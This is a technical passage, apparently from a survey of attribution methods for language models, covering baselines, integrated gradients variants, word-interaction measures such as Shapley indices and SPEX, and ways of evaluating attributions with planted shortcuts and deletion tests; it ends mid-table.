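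Erasure, LIME and SHAP can delete words instead of replacing them with stand-ins. The remaining tokens all come from the original text, but later words move to new positions, and the shorter text can mean something else. For example, deleting "not" from "The film is not good" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The score correctly measures the difference between the two sentences, but the deletion has reversed the review's claim rather than just removed information from it.

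Replacing a word, unlike deleting it, keeps the other words in their positions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* says many programs prefer replacement for this reason, since deletion can also change how the neighbouring text splits into tokens. The paper warns that results depend on the choice between replacement and deletion, and that comparisons should use the same kind of removal throughout. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT require replacement because they need a vector at every position.

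In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much removing words disturbs BERT classifiers on three tasks: classifying sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage.

| Change to the input | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | −3.5 | −4.9 | −1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | −2.2 | −4.9 | −0.2 |
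| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | −16.4 | −25.7 | −17.9 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy. Deleting one word hardly changes accuracy, so leave-one-out suffers little from unnatural inputs. The problem mainly affects methods that remove many words at once, which are the ones that can detect redundancy. Some of the fall in accuracy occurs because a review without half its words also contains less evidence, so the table gives an upper limit on the damage from unnatural text.

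### Paths through points that match no word

Integrated gradients has another problem, which is that it also uses gradients at points between the baseline and the text. Halfway from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is (1, 0.5), which may not be close to any word. All the words move together, so the model receives a whole sentence of vectors that may not be close to any words. The gradients there count as much as those near the real text.

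Discretized integrated gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Sinha Roy and Kundu's version works as follows:

1. Mark evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the word.
2. Find the words in the vocabulary nearest to each point.
3. Choose the neighbour that best fits between the baseline and the word in every dimension.
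4. Adjust any dimension that still falls outside that range.
5. Add up the gradients along the resulting path, each multiplied by the step to the next point.

Their even spacing improves on the original method, whose points could bunch together or lie far from the line. This reduced the error in completeness. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, the median error fell from 110% of the expected total to 15%. On the shorter sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it was still about 25%.

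Sinha Roy and Kundu report that their method finds more influential words than ordinary integrated gradients. On DistilBERT, removing its top words from the shorter sentences lowered the predicted probability by 0.389, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. But they also switched the baseline from padding to the mask token. For integrated gradients with the ordinary straight-line path, Enguehard got 0.251 with padding, almost the same as their result, and 0.445 with the mask token. In Enguehard's tests, the original discretized method also beat integrated gradients with padding, but did worse on most models and datasets with the mask token. The baseline seems to matter more than whether the path passes near real words.

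Enguehard's own method, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time and keeps all the others as they are. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^{(i)}$ is the original text with a mask token in place of that word alone, and the score is

$$a_i = (x_i - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\bar{x}^{(i)} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{(i)})\big)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{(i)})$$

where $b$ is the mask embedding. The program then divides all the scores by a common factor. The model never sees more than one unnatural word, and the choice of token matters less. On the sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the fall in probability was 0.466 with padding and 0.473 with the mask token for DistilBERT, and 0.393 and 0.392 for BERT. RoBERTa was more sensitive, especially on IMDB reviews, where the result rose from 0.291 to 0.404.

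Sequential integrated gradients changes only one word at a time, so its formula makes each word's score exactly the leave-one-out score with a mask token as the replacement, though Enguehard does not draw this conclusion. The method therefore gives both words in the capped sum zero, and counts the whole output twice for the minimum. Its scores don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for an all-mask baseline.

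Plain leave-one-out gives the same word scores with one forward pass per token and no gradients. Sequential integrated gradients runs forward and backward passes at many points for every word. Enguehard needed about five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one GPU. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the sequential method took ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients. It improved their results only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and only on one of two measures.

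### Replacements from a masked language model

If an unnatural input is the problem, a language model could fill the gap with a plausible word. In 2020, two groups of researchers proposed a method called input marginalization, which replaces a word with each of BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's predictions:

$$a_i = \text{log-odds}\, f(x) - \text{log-odds} \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

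Here $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability BERT gives to word $w$ at the empty position, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with that word filled in. Like conditional SHAP, the method uses the surrounding words to determine what the missing word could have been.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that averaging the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions for a word, weighted by their probabilities, works better than deleting the word. One of their examples is a positive review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 98% in that position, so most of the average comes from the original text. If the classifier's probability were 0.9 with "stepping" and 0 with any other word, the average would still be 0.88, and "stepping" would get a very low score even though the prediction depends on it completely.

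BERT correctly guessed the missing word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on the three tasks, usually with confidence. The scores for words it guessed correctly and confidently stayed near zero even after the researchers replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, so they reflected BERT's predictions rather than the classifier.

The earlier evidence for input marginalization came from a test that also used BERT to replace words. When Pham and colleagues deleted words instead, input marginalization ranked last of four methods. It was also no better than simple deletion when they retrained the classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, a test that doesn't depend on how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs. On long passages, input marginalization recovered only 6% of the words that people had marked as important, compared with 29% for deletion.

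Pham and colleagues applied the same idea to LIME, using BERT's top suggestion to fill every gap in LIME's altered copies. The resulting scores did slightly but consistently better in all three versions of the retraining test, though they did not agree better with people's choices of important words. When only one word is missing, BERT restores the original too often. Realistic replacements seem to help when half the text is missing, perhaps because BERT then has less context from which to recover the original words.

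ReAgent, a method for autoregressive models, replaces tokens in the prompt with plausible alternatives. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, it does this repeatedly and measures how the probability of the next token changes. When a word is predictable, its replacement may be the same word or a synonym, and the output will hardly change, so it is worth reading a sample of the altered texts before interpreting the scores.

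### A procedure for choosing

No candidate wins on every model, so the choice has to come from the question and from a few checks on the model itself.

1. **State the contrast.** "Why did the model mention beaches for someone in Palm Coast and not for someone in Seattle?" calls for "Seattle" as the replacement. "Which words in this review led to a negative label?" calls for something close to no information, such as mask tokens for a BERT-type classifier. Anyone who reports the scores should name the baseline next to them.

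2. **Hold special tokens fixed.** A model may need its start, end and separator markers in order to work at all. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers when they explained a translation model, and Sinha Roy and Kundu never masked the separator between a question and its passage. For chat models, *Tracing the Evidence* leaves the tokens of the chat template alone and keeps the generated response unchanged. These tokens then score zero because they are the same in both runs, which doesn't mean that the model ignores them.

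3. **Check the score at the baseline.** Run the model on a baseline with as many tokens as the text. For two classes, the difference between the logits should be near zero. For a fixed response, the log-probability should be well below its value with the real prompt. If it is almost as high, there is little left to explain, and the scores may consist mostly of small positive and negative amounts that cancel.

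4. **Repeat with a second baseline and report what changes.** The second baseline should be of a different kind. Padding and zero vectors can be nearly the same, since some models have a padding embedding made of zeros, so agreement between them would prove little. A useful report lists the words that changed sign and those that entered or left the top few. Conclusions about words that keep their sign and approximate rank are safer. For the others, the report should give both scores and the baseline that produced each one.

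## Finding which words act together

A list with one score per word can't show which words depend on each other, whatever the baseline. Bastings and Filippova write that such a list counts as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and suggest adding the dependencies between important words. Several methods now measure these dependencies, but they produce many more numbers and usually require many more model runs.

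### Either word or both words

Suppose a model outputs 0 for a text without two particular words and 1 for the text with both. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, whether either word is enough or the model needs both:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one word | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
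| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 |

Leave-one-out separates the two cases, but a score of 0 could also belong to a word that the model ignores. The pairwise interaction measures the dependency directly:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

This is the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting each word's effect alone. It is also the amount by which one word's presence changes the other's effect. It is 0 for words that act independently.

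*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) calls a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy. That reading works for words that raise the score. Suppose the score measures positive sentiment, and "dull" and "boring" each lower it from 0 to −1, but together lower it no further. The interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1, although the words are redundant. Interpreting an interaction therefore requires first checking what each word does alone.

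The interaction between words also depends on whether the target score is a logit or a probability. If two words independently add 2 each to a logit of 0, their interaction in logits is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. That number reflects only the ceiling on probabilities, so logits are usually better for finding how words combine.

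### "Not bad" in numbers

Imagine a sentiment model with these scores, where positive numbers mean praise:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Removing "not" lowers the score from 1 to −2, so its leave-one-out score is 3. Removing "bad" lowers the score from 1 to −0.5, so its leave-one-out score is 1.5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of −0.5 and 3, which is 1.25. For "bad" it is the average of −2 and 1.5, which is −0.25. The interaction between the two words is 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 3.5.

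A heat map of the Shapley values would show "not" as clearly positive and "bad" as almost neutral, even though both words are negative by themselves. The leave-one-out score of 1.5 for "bad" correctly measures the effect of deleting the word, but a reader could take it to mean that the model treats "bad" as praise. Both results are explained by the interaction between the words, which raised the phrase's score by 3.5 from the −2.5 it would have had if they had acted independently.

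With only two words, a word's Shapley value is its leave-one-out score minus half the interaction (3 − 1.75 = 1.25 for "not"), and its effect alone is the leave-one-out score minus the whole interaction (3 − 3.5 = −0.5). When a word's leave-one-out score is near zero but its Shapley value isn't, another word probably has the same effect. When the leave-one-out score is much larger than the Shapley value, the word probably depends on another word. If the effect alone and the leave-one-out score have opposite signs, as they do for both words here, the other word reverses the word's meaning.

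In a longer text, the same check needs four runs: with the full text, without the first word, without the second, and without both. It can still miss a dependency that involves a third word. For the classifier that needs only one of "dull", "boring" and "tedious", checking any two gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because the third word keeps the output at 1.

### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index deals with this by averaging the interaction over contexts in which other words are missing, just as a Shapley value averages a word's effect:

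$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big(v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\Big)$$

For "dull" and "boring", the interaction is −1 without "tedious" and 0 with it, so the index is −0.5.

These indices break completeness if we simply add them to the Shapley values. The three words score 1/3 each and the three pairs −0.5 each, for a total of −0.5, while the output rises by 1. Muschalik and colleagues describe several corrected versions, in which the user chooses the largest group that can receive a score. With pairs as the largest group, the same classifier gives:

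| Index | Each word | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 0.83 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.83 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1.00 | −0.67 | 1 |

k-SII keeps the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and adjusts the scores of smaller ones. Shapley–Taylor, with pairs as the limit, gives each word its effect alone and assigns everything else to pairs. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best predict the model's outputs on altered texts. Muschalik and colleagues suggest k-SII as the default, and warn that people can misread the results if they choose an index that doesn't suit their purpose.

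Readers are likely to misread the scores for single words, because these change when the user asks for pairs. For "not bad", k-SII without pairs gives the Shapley values, 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". With pairs, it gives −0.5 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 3.5 for the pair. Both sets add up to 1, but the score for "not" changes from positive to negative. A report that shows word scores from an interaction method therefore needs to show the pair scores beside them.

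The extra scores describe the model more accurately. For the three-word classifier, adding up Shapley values predicts 0.33 for a text with one of the words and 0.67 for a text with two, but the true output is 1 in both cases. With the pairs from k-SII, the predictions are 0.83 and 1.17. Muschalik and colleagues found that adding pairs also greatly improved predictions of real models' outputs for altered inputs, though the gain was smaller where the important groups had many members.

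Like exact Shapley values, exact interactions require running the model on every subset of the input. For longer inputs, Muschalik and colleagues' shapiq software estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. No estimator was best on all 100 benchmark problems, though regression methods related to Kernel SHAP did best at explaining single predictions. According to the shapiq package page, users get pairwise scores by choosing "k-SII" and a maximum order of 2. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built shapiq into a toolkit for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers.

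### Integrated Hessians

Users who can access a model's internals have another option. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a word's integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the input. They apply integrated gradients to that score, which shows how much each other word contributed to it. For two different inputs $i$ and $j$, the result is

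$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(b + \alpha\beta(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. Each input also has a score with itself, $\Gamma_{ii}$, which is its integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with the other inputs. All the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

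Integrated Hessians is better for comparing pairs within one text than for stating how much of the output depends on a combination. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, $\Gamma_{12}$, $\Gamma_{21}$, $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ are all 0.25. The method therefore attributes half of the output to the inputs' separate effects, although neither input has any effect alone. The four-run formula gives an interaction of 1.

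Integrated Hessians is most clearly useful when the scores for single features cancel out. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to output a high value if exactly one of two features is present. When both are present, the output equals its baseline value, and integrated gradients gives each feature a score of zero, the same as when both are absent. Integrated Hessians gives a strong negative interaction when both are present and none when both are absent.

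They then compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". This is consistent with DistilBERT's higher accuracy on film reviews (about 91%, against about 82% for the convolutional network), but one sentence can't show that negation explains the whole gap.

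In another review, "painfully" had a negative attribution in DistilBERT but a large positive interaction with "funny". Several negative adjectives about the same film also interacted positively with each other, as with "dull" and "boring", because each additional one lowers the score by less than it would alone.

Integrated Hessians takes gradients of gradients at many points between the baseline and the text, but it doesn't need a separate run for each pair of inputs. It is therefore slower than other methods for a few inputs but faster for hundreds. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled Shapley interaction index would need 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples on a small network with 500 inputs. In simulations with known interactions, Integrated Hessians ranked the important pairs better than the other methods tested, except possibly the Shapley index.

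ReLU networks need an extra step because they are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so every interaction would come out as zero. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, a smooth curve that approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The network needs no retraining, but the scores then describe a slightly different model. The method also scores only pairs and needs a baseline, with the same difficulties of choosing one for text.

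### SPEX

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Scoring every group is impractical, but most may not matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few that do, using only the model's outputs.

The SPEX paper opens with the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" makes the sentence negative. Methods that assign one score per word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX reports a strong interaction between the two.

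SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of on-off patterns:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of hidden words, and each group of words $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$. The group adds $F(T)$ if an even number of its words are hidden and subtracts it if the number is odd. Computing these coefficients is called a Fourier transform. For "not bad", the pair's coefficient is (0 + 0.5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 0.875, a quarter of the interaction of 3.5. In longer texts, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average interaction, with all combinations of the other words weighted equally.

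The search relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero, and works in three steps:

1. SPEX hides words in carefully chosen patterns that sort the coefficients into a few hundred bins. Each bin gives only the sum of its coefficients, but if large ones are rare, most bins contain at most one.
2. It repeats the runs with extra words switched on or off. A large coefficient changes sign in some of these runs and not in others, depending on which words are in its group. The sequence of signs identifies the group. Because smaller coefficients act as noise, SPEX reads the sequence with an error-correcting code, the technique that recovers messages sent over a poor connection.
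3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which may leave a single large one in other bins, and continues until it finds no more.

At the setting Kang and colleagues used for their main results, SPEX needs 21,504 model runs for a text with 12 to 36 inputs, 31,488 for one with 93 to 215, and 43,008 for one with about 1,000 to 2,000. The number grows slowly with length but is high even for short texts. For 14 inputs or fewer, running the model on every subset takes fewer runs and gives exact answers.

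Kang and colleagues hid words at random and tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output. They scored this with $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from HotpotQA and from DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic.

| Inputs | SPEX | Regression on all pairs | LIME | SHAP |
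|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | Too slow | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | Too slow | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | Too slow | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Including interactions clearly helps, though on long DROP passages SPEX was only slightly ahead of LIME. A regression with a term for every pair of words did about as well as SPEX where it was feasible. SHAP's negative scores are less serious than they look, because Shapley values must add up to the full change in output but need not predict the output when a random half of the words is removed. Estimation error in long texts probably lowered the scores further.

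The test also suits SPEX because both treat every combination of hidden words as equally likely. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard Fourier transform makes this assumption, and extends the transform to other distributions. In a 300-word text, almost every random combination keeps 40% to 60% of the words. SPEX's interactions therefore describe how words act when about half the text is hidden, which can differ from how they act in the complete text. As in ContextCite, the assumption also makes large redundant groups hard to detect, because random deletion rarely removes every copy.

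### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation in *ProxySPEX* by using a second regularity. They noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. On film reviews and image captions, they dropped one member at a time from each of the strongest groups. On average, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest.

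Decision trees learn such patterns well because a tree splits on one word and then splits on other words that matter once that word is present or absent. ProxySPEX runs the model on random combinations of words and trains a series of small trees to predict the outputs, each correcting the errors of those before it. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

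ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. Total time fell less, by a factor of three for DistilBERT and five for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ runs, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs. With that many runs, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25% better than a Lasso fit with one score per word, while SPEX had too few runs to beat Lasso on most tasks. As the runs increased, ProxySPEX kept improving after the Lasso fit had stopped.

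The trees are poor at finding interactions without strong subgroups. For example, if an output is 1 when exactly one of two words is present, neither word has any effect on average, so there is no basis for the tree's first split. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in simulations with such isolated interactions.

The trees can also make errors that more data don't fully remove. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which adds a correction for these errors. Interaction scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores, so ProxySHAP can take the trees' interactions and add an estimate of the interactions in what the trees got wrong. With enough runs, the result approaches the true values even if the trees are poor. Thies and colleagues report lower error for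 ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX and a regression method from shapiq, with both few and many runs, including on problems with thousands of inputs. The shapiq documentation now lists SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP among its estimators.

### Cost and readability

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-run check | Outputs | 4 runs for one pair | One pair, with all other words present |
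| Exact Shapley interactions | Outputs | $2^n$ runs | Groups of any size |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives | Gradients of gradients at many points | All pairs |
| SPEX | Outputs | 31,488 runs for 100 inputs | A few large interactions |
| ProxySPEX | Outputs | About 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs | Interactions with strong subgroups |

For many questions, analyzing sentences or phrases instead of single words helps more than running the model more times. Ten sentences or phrases have 1,024 subsets, so a user can calculate every interaction among them exactly and then look inside the one or two groups that matter.

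The results are harder to interpret than to obtain. A heat map can show 100 word scores at a glance, but there is no comparable display for 200 coefficients for overlapping groups, and readers can't tell from a large coefficient for four words whether the model needs all four or treats some as substitutes. Both SPEX papers list this difficulty among their limitations. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are more critical, even though Yu helped to develop SPEX. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. SPEX partially met three, and its developers had not addressed the other two: whether different users interpret the output the same way, and whether acting on it leads to confirmed improvements. On HotpotQA, for example, its developers compared groups of sentences with human annotations that list the relevant sentences but not how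 they combine.

Editing the text can test an explanation suggested by an interaction. Kang and colleagues gave two models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which the researchers took as a sign that the model was answering the famous version from memory. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewording those parts. For Llama-3.2-3B, SPEX gave harmful scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever might strain a muscle. That is another reason not to pull it, so the sentence should have helped the model. When Kang and colleagues deleted it, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

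## Testing an attribution and comparing the methods

Researchers usually can't check an attribution against a correct answer, because nobody knows exactly which words a trained model uses. They can get round this by training a model to rely on words they chose. Otherwise they depend on indirect evidence, such as how far the output falls when they remove the top-scoring words, which can make a method look better for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

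### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on a model's training data but not in general. Film-review classifiers, for example, can learn to ignore most of a review that contains "3 out of 10". For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers planted shortcuts on purpose and checked which attribution methods found them. They used invented tokens in three ways:

- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
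- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** The text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

They inserted the tokens at random places in ordinary texts, labelled each text by the rule, and added these texts to the training data, increasing its size by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put only one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. Models trained on the mixed data then correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing the planted tokens, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the mixed-data models' labels, so a good attribution should rank them first.

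The main measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. It counts the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. These are the results for short film-review sentences with BERT and with an LSTM:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
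| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The special token is the mask token for BERT and the "unknown" token for the LSTM. Both versions of integrated gradients explain the logit.

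On the two-token shortcuts, the gradient norm was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. On a dataset of toxic comments, a reader would have to go 26 tokens down its ranking for the LSTM, on average, to find both tokens of the context shortcut. The single-token test on film-review sentences did not reveal this weakness, since the gradient norm scored 0.95 there. Gradient times input had a similar problem on the LSTM. For long IMDB reviews, its precision was 1.00 with a single token but 0.35 with a token in context, which is lower than the 0.5 a method gets if it always finds one token of a pair and misses the other.

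LIME was the most consistent method in the table, never scoring below 0.77. It did worse on longer texts such as the toxic comments, where it found only 59% of the context shortcut's tokens in BERT.

### How much the settings matter

Changing a method's settings could matter as much as changing the method. For BERT, taking the length of the gradient vector gave a precision of 0.99 on the single-token sentences, but averaging its dimensions gave about 0.4, probably because positive and negative values cancel. An earlier study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averaging and found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time, a result that a reader could easily have blamed on gradients in general.

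The baseline was just as important for integrated gradients. For BERT on IMDB reviews with a single planted token, the method's precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.28 with padding. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. For LIME, 1,000 copies were clearly better than 100, but 3,000 added little. Replacing words with the "unknown" token usually worked better than masking or deleting them.

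Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.71 to 0.48 on BERT, but didn't change the precision of the gradient norm. With two classes, the probability's gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by the same number for every token, so the gradient norm ranks the tokens in the same order. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and that number changes from point to point, so the ranking can change.

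In the table, integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient times input to two decimal places on BERT, for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This could happen because BERT normalises the size of each token's vector before using it. If the integration path shrinks the vectors just before that step, normalisation cancels the shrinking, and every gradient on the path points in the same direction. The gradient would also be almost at right angles to the vector, so their product would be close to zero for every token and the resulting ranking would be mostly noise.

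The researchers conclude that the gradient norm is the best choice for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT, but they trained each model only once and did not test SHAP, DeepLIFT or leave-one-out. Their finding also doesn't mean that the gradient norm explains predictions well, because the norm has no sign and so can't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

### Why a list of present words cannot show their order

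A method can identify both tokens of an ordered pair without showing that their order matters. LIME and SHAP describe each altered copy of the text by which words it contains, and the remaining words always keep their original order, so none of the copies shows how the model's output changes when two words swap places.

Suppose a model gives label 0 a probability of 1 for "#0 … #1" and 0 for "#1 … #0", and a probability of 0.5 if either token is missing. In the first text, whichever token we add second raises the probability of label 0 from 0.5 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The same calculation for label 1 in the second text also gives 0.25 each, so the tokens have identical scores even though the texts have opposite labels. Their interaction is 0.5 in both texts, so measuring interactions doesn't reveal the role of order either. Testing whether order matters requires swapping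 the tokens and running the model again.

Random deletion can also destroy short phrases, since a copy that lacks half its words rarely keeps several neighbouring words together. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) therefore replaces LIME's samples with random substrings of one to six words. This version, LIMSSE, fits a linear model to the outputs for 3,000 such substrings. The substrings preserve word order within phrases, but none contains two words more than five positions apart.

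### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Poerner and colleagues wanted tests on natural language that did not depend on people marking the important words, because people may mark the wrong ones. In their collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" were in posts about electronics. A classifier would probably learn to treat the name as evidence of that topic, but their human annotator did not mark it. An attribution that highlighted the name would look implausible but might be faithful.

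The first test joins fragments of different documents into one. If the classifier labels the result "electronics", the word that the attribution method scores highest should come from a fragment of an electronics post. The test used newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews, with five types of recurrent and convolutional network for each.

The second test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb must agree with "link", so "link" should get the highest score. One version of LIMSSE gave "editor" the highest score instead. This counts as correct only on an easier measure, which accepts any noun with the predicted number because the network might really have used the wrong noun. For "few if any events in history", the network predicted a plural verb, but one version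 of integrated gradients gave the highest score to "history", which is singular and so counts as wrong on both measures.

Poerner and colleagues compared these methods with DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and several erasure and gradient methods. LIMSSE did best on the hybrid documents. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation were the most consistent across the experiments. Their version of DeepLIFT was close to the Rescale rule, used a baseline of zeros, and treated the gates of recurrent networks as fixed weights. Fixing the gates avoids the double counting that Ancona and colleagues found when both factors of a product receive credit, but it also means the gates receive no credit.

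These results are good evidence for DeepLIFT on the networks of 2018, but not on transformers, the attention-based networks that include BERT and current language models. The hybrid test also assumes that the strongest evidence for a label lies in a fragment with that label. This should be true on average, but if the classifier relies on a stray header from another post, a faithful method loses a point for highlighting it.

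### Deletion scores

Most comparisons have no known answer and use deletion instead. Let $r$ be the top-scoring words of a text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $f$ is usually the probability of the predicted class. If the attribution has found the important words, removing them should lower the output a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those words should preserve the output, so low sufficiency is good. Some versions remove more and more words and measure the area under the resulting curve.

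These scores favour methods that use the same kind of deletion. If $r$ is one word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out on average. If sufficiency keeps one word, the best possible method is to run the model on each word alone. A method that searches for the ten words whose removal together lowers the output most would score highest on any test that removes ten words. None of these results shows that a method describes how the model handled the full text.

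Test results also depend on what replaces the removed words. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, input marginalization looked good when BERT replaced the words but came last when the researchers deleted them. DeltaTrace had a similar advantage because its tests masked words with its own baseline token. A fairer test uses a replacement that none of the methods used, or reports results for several replacements. Unnatural inputs remain a problem in either case.

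Redundancy can make a deletion score useless. If a model outputs 1 for any review containing "dull", "boring" or "tedious", removing "dull" from a review with all three doesn't change the output, and neither does removing "the". An attribution that ranks "dull" first and one that ranks "the" first therefore both get a comprehensiveness of 0 when the test removes one word. Their scores can differ only when the test removes at least three words, so using a single cut-off can hide the difference between a good method and a useless one.

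### Early comparisons

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, combined a deletion test with four others. They masked from 0 to 100% of the words in steps of 10. They also measured agreement with words that people had marked, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, and whether similar internal activity led to similar scores, both across models and across texts. Their overall figure is the average of the five results, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For BERT it was:

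| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
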